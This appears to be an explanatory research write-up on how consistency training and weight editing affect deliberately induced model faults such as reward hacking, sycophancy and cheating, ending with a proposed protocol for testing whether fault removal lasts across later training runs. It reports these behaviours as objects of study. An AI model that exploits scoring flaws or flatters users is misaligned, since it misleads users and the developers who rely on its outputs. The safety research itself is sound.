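Later training can change several behaviours at once, even when nobody designed it to affect them. *Consistency training* teaches a model to respond similarly under related conditions, usually using its own outputs as the training signal. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven versions of it to models with deliberate faults, including reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and sycophancy on questions about greatest common divisors, which they induced using Azarbal and colleagues' method.

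Two of the versions pair a clean prompt with a copy that contains a biasing cue, such as a user's wrong answer. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to answer the second prompt as it answers the first. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead reduces the difference between the internal activations $h_\ell$ that the two prompts produce at each of $L$ layers:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{ACT}}=\frac{\alpha}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathrm{MSE}\big(h_\ell^{\text{clean}},\,h_\ell^{\text{cue}}\big)$$

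MSE is the mean squared error, and $\alpha$ is a small scaling factor. The table gives the average change in each fault, in percentage points, over 20 runs.

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on a misleading word in reviews | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The models started with an average reward-hacking rate of 76% across the whole study, so these reductions are large. A developer who tested only for reward hacking would have judged both methods successful and missed the rise in sycophancy. That rise was consistent for ACT, where sycophancy fell in only two of the 20 runs. For BCT, the average increase could be due to chance, since sycophancy fell in seven runs.

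Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviours that are already stable. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. But part of the result may be due to severe damage to the model's capabilities, which might leave it unable to exploit a scoring flaw or correct a user's arithmetic. One of their tables puts average scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, at 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Their capability tables are inconsistent, however, so the extent of the damage is unclear.

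Earlier studies found that both methods could reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models, which in the earlier work mostly answered the clean prompts honestly. If they are right, consistency training might help preserve the removal of flattery when it comes afterwards, but strengthen the flattery when it comes first. Their own example fits this explanation poorly, because its clean prompt just asks for a greatest common divisor and gives the model no opinion to agree with.

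Simpler procedures had side effects too. Self-refinement, in which a model revises its drafts and then trains on the revisions, lowered reward hacking by 11.6 points but raised sycophancy by 7.8. Training on unrevised answers, with no selection among candidates, lowered reward hacking by 7.1 points and barely changed sycophancy.

These effects also varied between models. Methods that train on a model's own answers raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed it in the instruction-tuned version. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, these methods raised reward hacking by an average of 23 points, although that average comes from only ten runs.

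### Changing one of two matching facts

A model can also stop giving an answer while keeping the information behind it. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) studied this using a 31-million-parameter language model trained entirely on invented facts. Each fact links a subject to a value through a relationship, as "works at" links a person to a company. For each of 170,000 subjects, the relationships $r_1$ and $r_2$ always had the same value, either 0 or 1. Iofinova and Alistarh then changed $r_1$ and checked the effect on $r_2$.

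ROME, a method that edits the weights of a chosen layer to change a single fact, changed $r_1$ every time but $r_2$ only 90% of the time. In another experiment, the model was fine-tuned to give the same value of $r_1$ for every subject, so that it would forget the original values. Fine-tuning all the weights freely produced the new $r_1$ but left $r_2$ almost intact. Low-rank updates, which restrict how the weights can change, changed $r_2$ more often.

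They also trained a model on facts that followed from one another, such as where Mary works, where her employer is and where Mary lives. Changing Mary's employer almost never changed her town. The model seems to have memorised these facts separately, since it could learn only about 80,000 subjects accurately, compared with 120,000 when the facts were independent. A link that is obvious in the data may therefore be weak or absent inside the model.

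The two outputs were perfectly correlated throughout training, yet it was still possible to change one and keep the other. Precise editing might therefore remove an artifact without losing the desirable behaviour it always accompanied.

The same result suggests that the knowledge was not removed. Because $r_1$ and $r_2$ always matched, anyone who asks the edited model for $r_2$ can work out the old value of $r_1$. Iofinova and Alistarh conclude that full fine-tuning changed the output without removing the original information. Later training might make that information affect $r_1$ again, but they did not test this.

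Developers would not always want the correlated behaviour to survive. They would want a model to keep a dancer's movement after it stops generating deformed limbs, but they would not want it to keep flattering users after it stops using stock phrases.

The forgetting experiment may also overstate how easily the two facts separate. Half of its fine-tuning data consisted of other relationships with their original values, presumably including $r_2$. If so, the training partly taught the model to keep $r_2$. The model was tiny, and behaviours such as warmth or movement are much less clear-cut than a fact with two possible values.

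### Testing after each training run

To settle whether an intervention lasts, researchers would need to put the treated model through several further training runs and measure both the artifact and the protected behaviours after each. The runs should include ordinary reasoning problems, general preference training, consistency training and some data that contains the artifact. The original model should go through the same runs as a control.

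Let $A_j$ be the artifact rate after run $j$ and $W_j$ the score for a desirable behaviour. What remains of the intervention's effects is then

$$\Delta A_j=A_j^{\text{original}}-A_j^{\text{treated}},\qquad \Delta W_j=W_j^{\text{original}}-W_j^{\text{treated}}$$

If $\Delta A_j$ shrinks to zero, the removal was temporary. If $\Delta W_j$ grows, the intervention has made the desirable behaviour more fragile, even if it looked safe at first. Suppose a treated video model's motion score falls from 80 to 74 over three runs, while the original model's score falls from 84 to 78 over the same runs. The loss due to the intervention is still 4 points. If the original had stayed at 84, the loss would have grown to 10.

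Several runs are necessary because small changes can accumulate. On GPT-OSS-20B, one run on reasoning problems doubled the odds of cheating. If three runs each doubled the odds, the cheating rate would rise from 5.9% to about 33% for the model trained with supervised fine-tuning, and from 2.0% to about 14% for the model trained with PEARL. The doubling may not repeat. On Qwen3-4B, the same run raised the cheating rate of the supervised fine-tuned model only from 3.9% to 4.5%.

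Researchers who create a fault deliberately can also test whether a hidden trace of it remains after suppression. They would train a copy of the model that never had the fault on the same suppression data, then compare how quickly the two copies learn the fault when both start out showing it at the same rate. If the fault arose during ordinary training, there may be no clean copy, and researchers could only compare how quickly the fault returns after different interventions.
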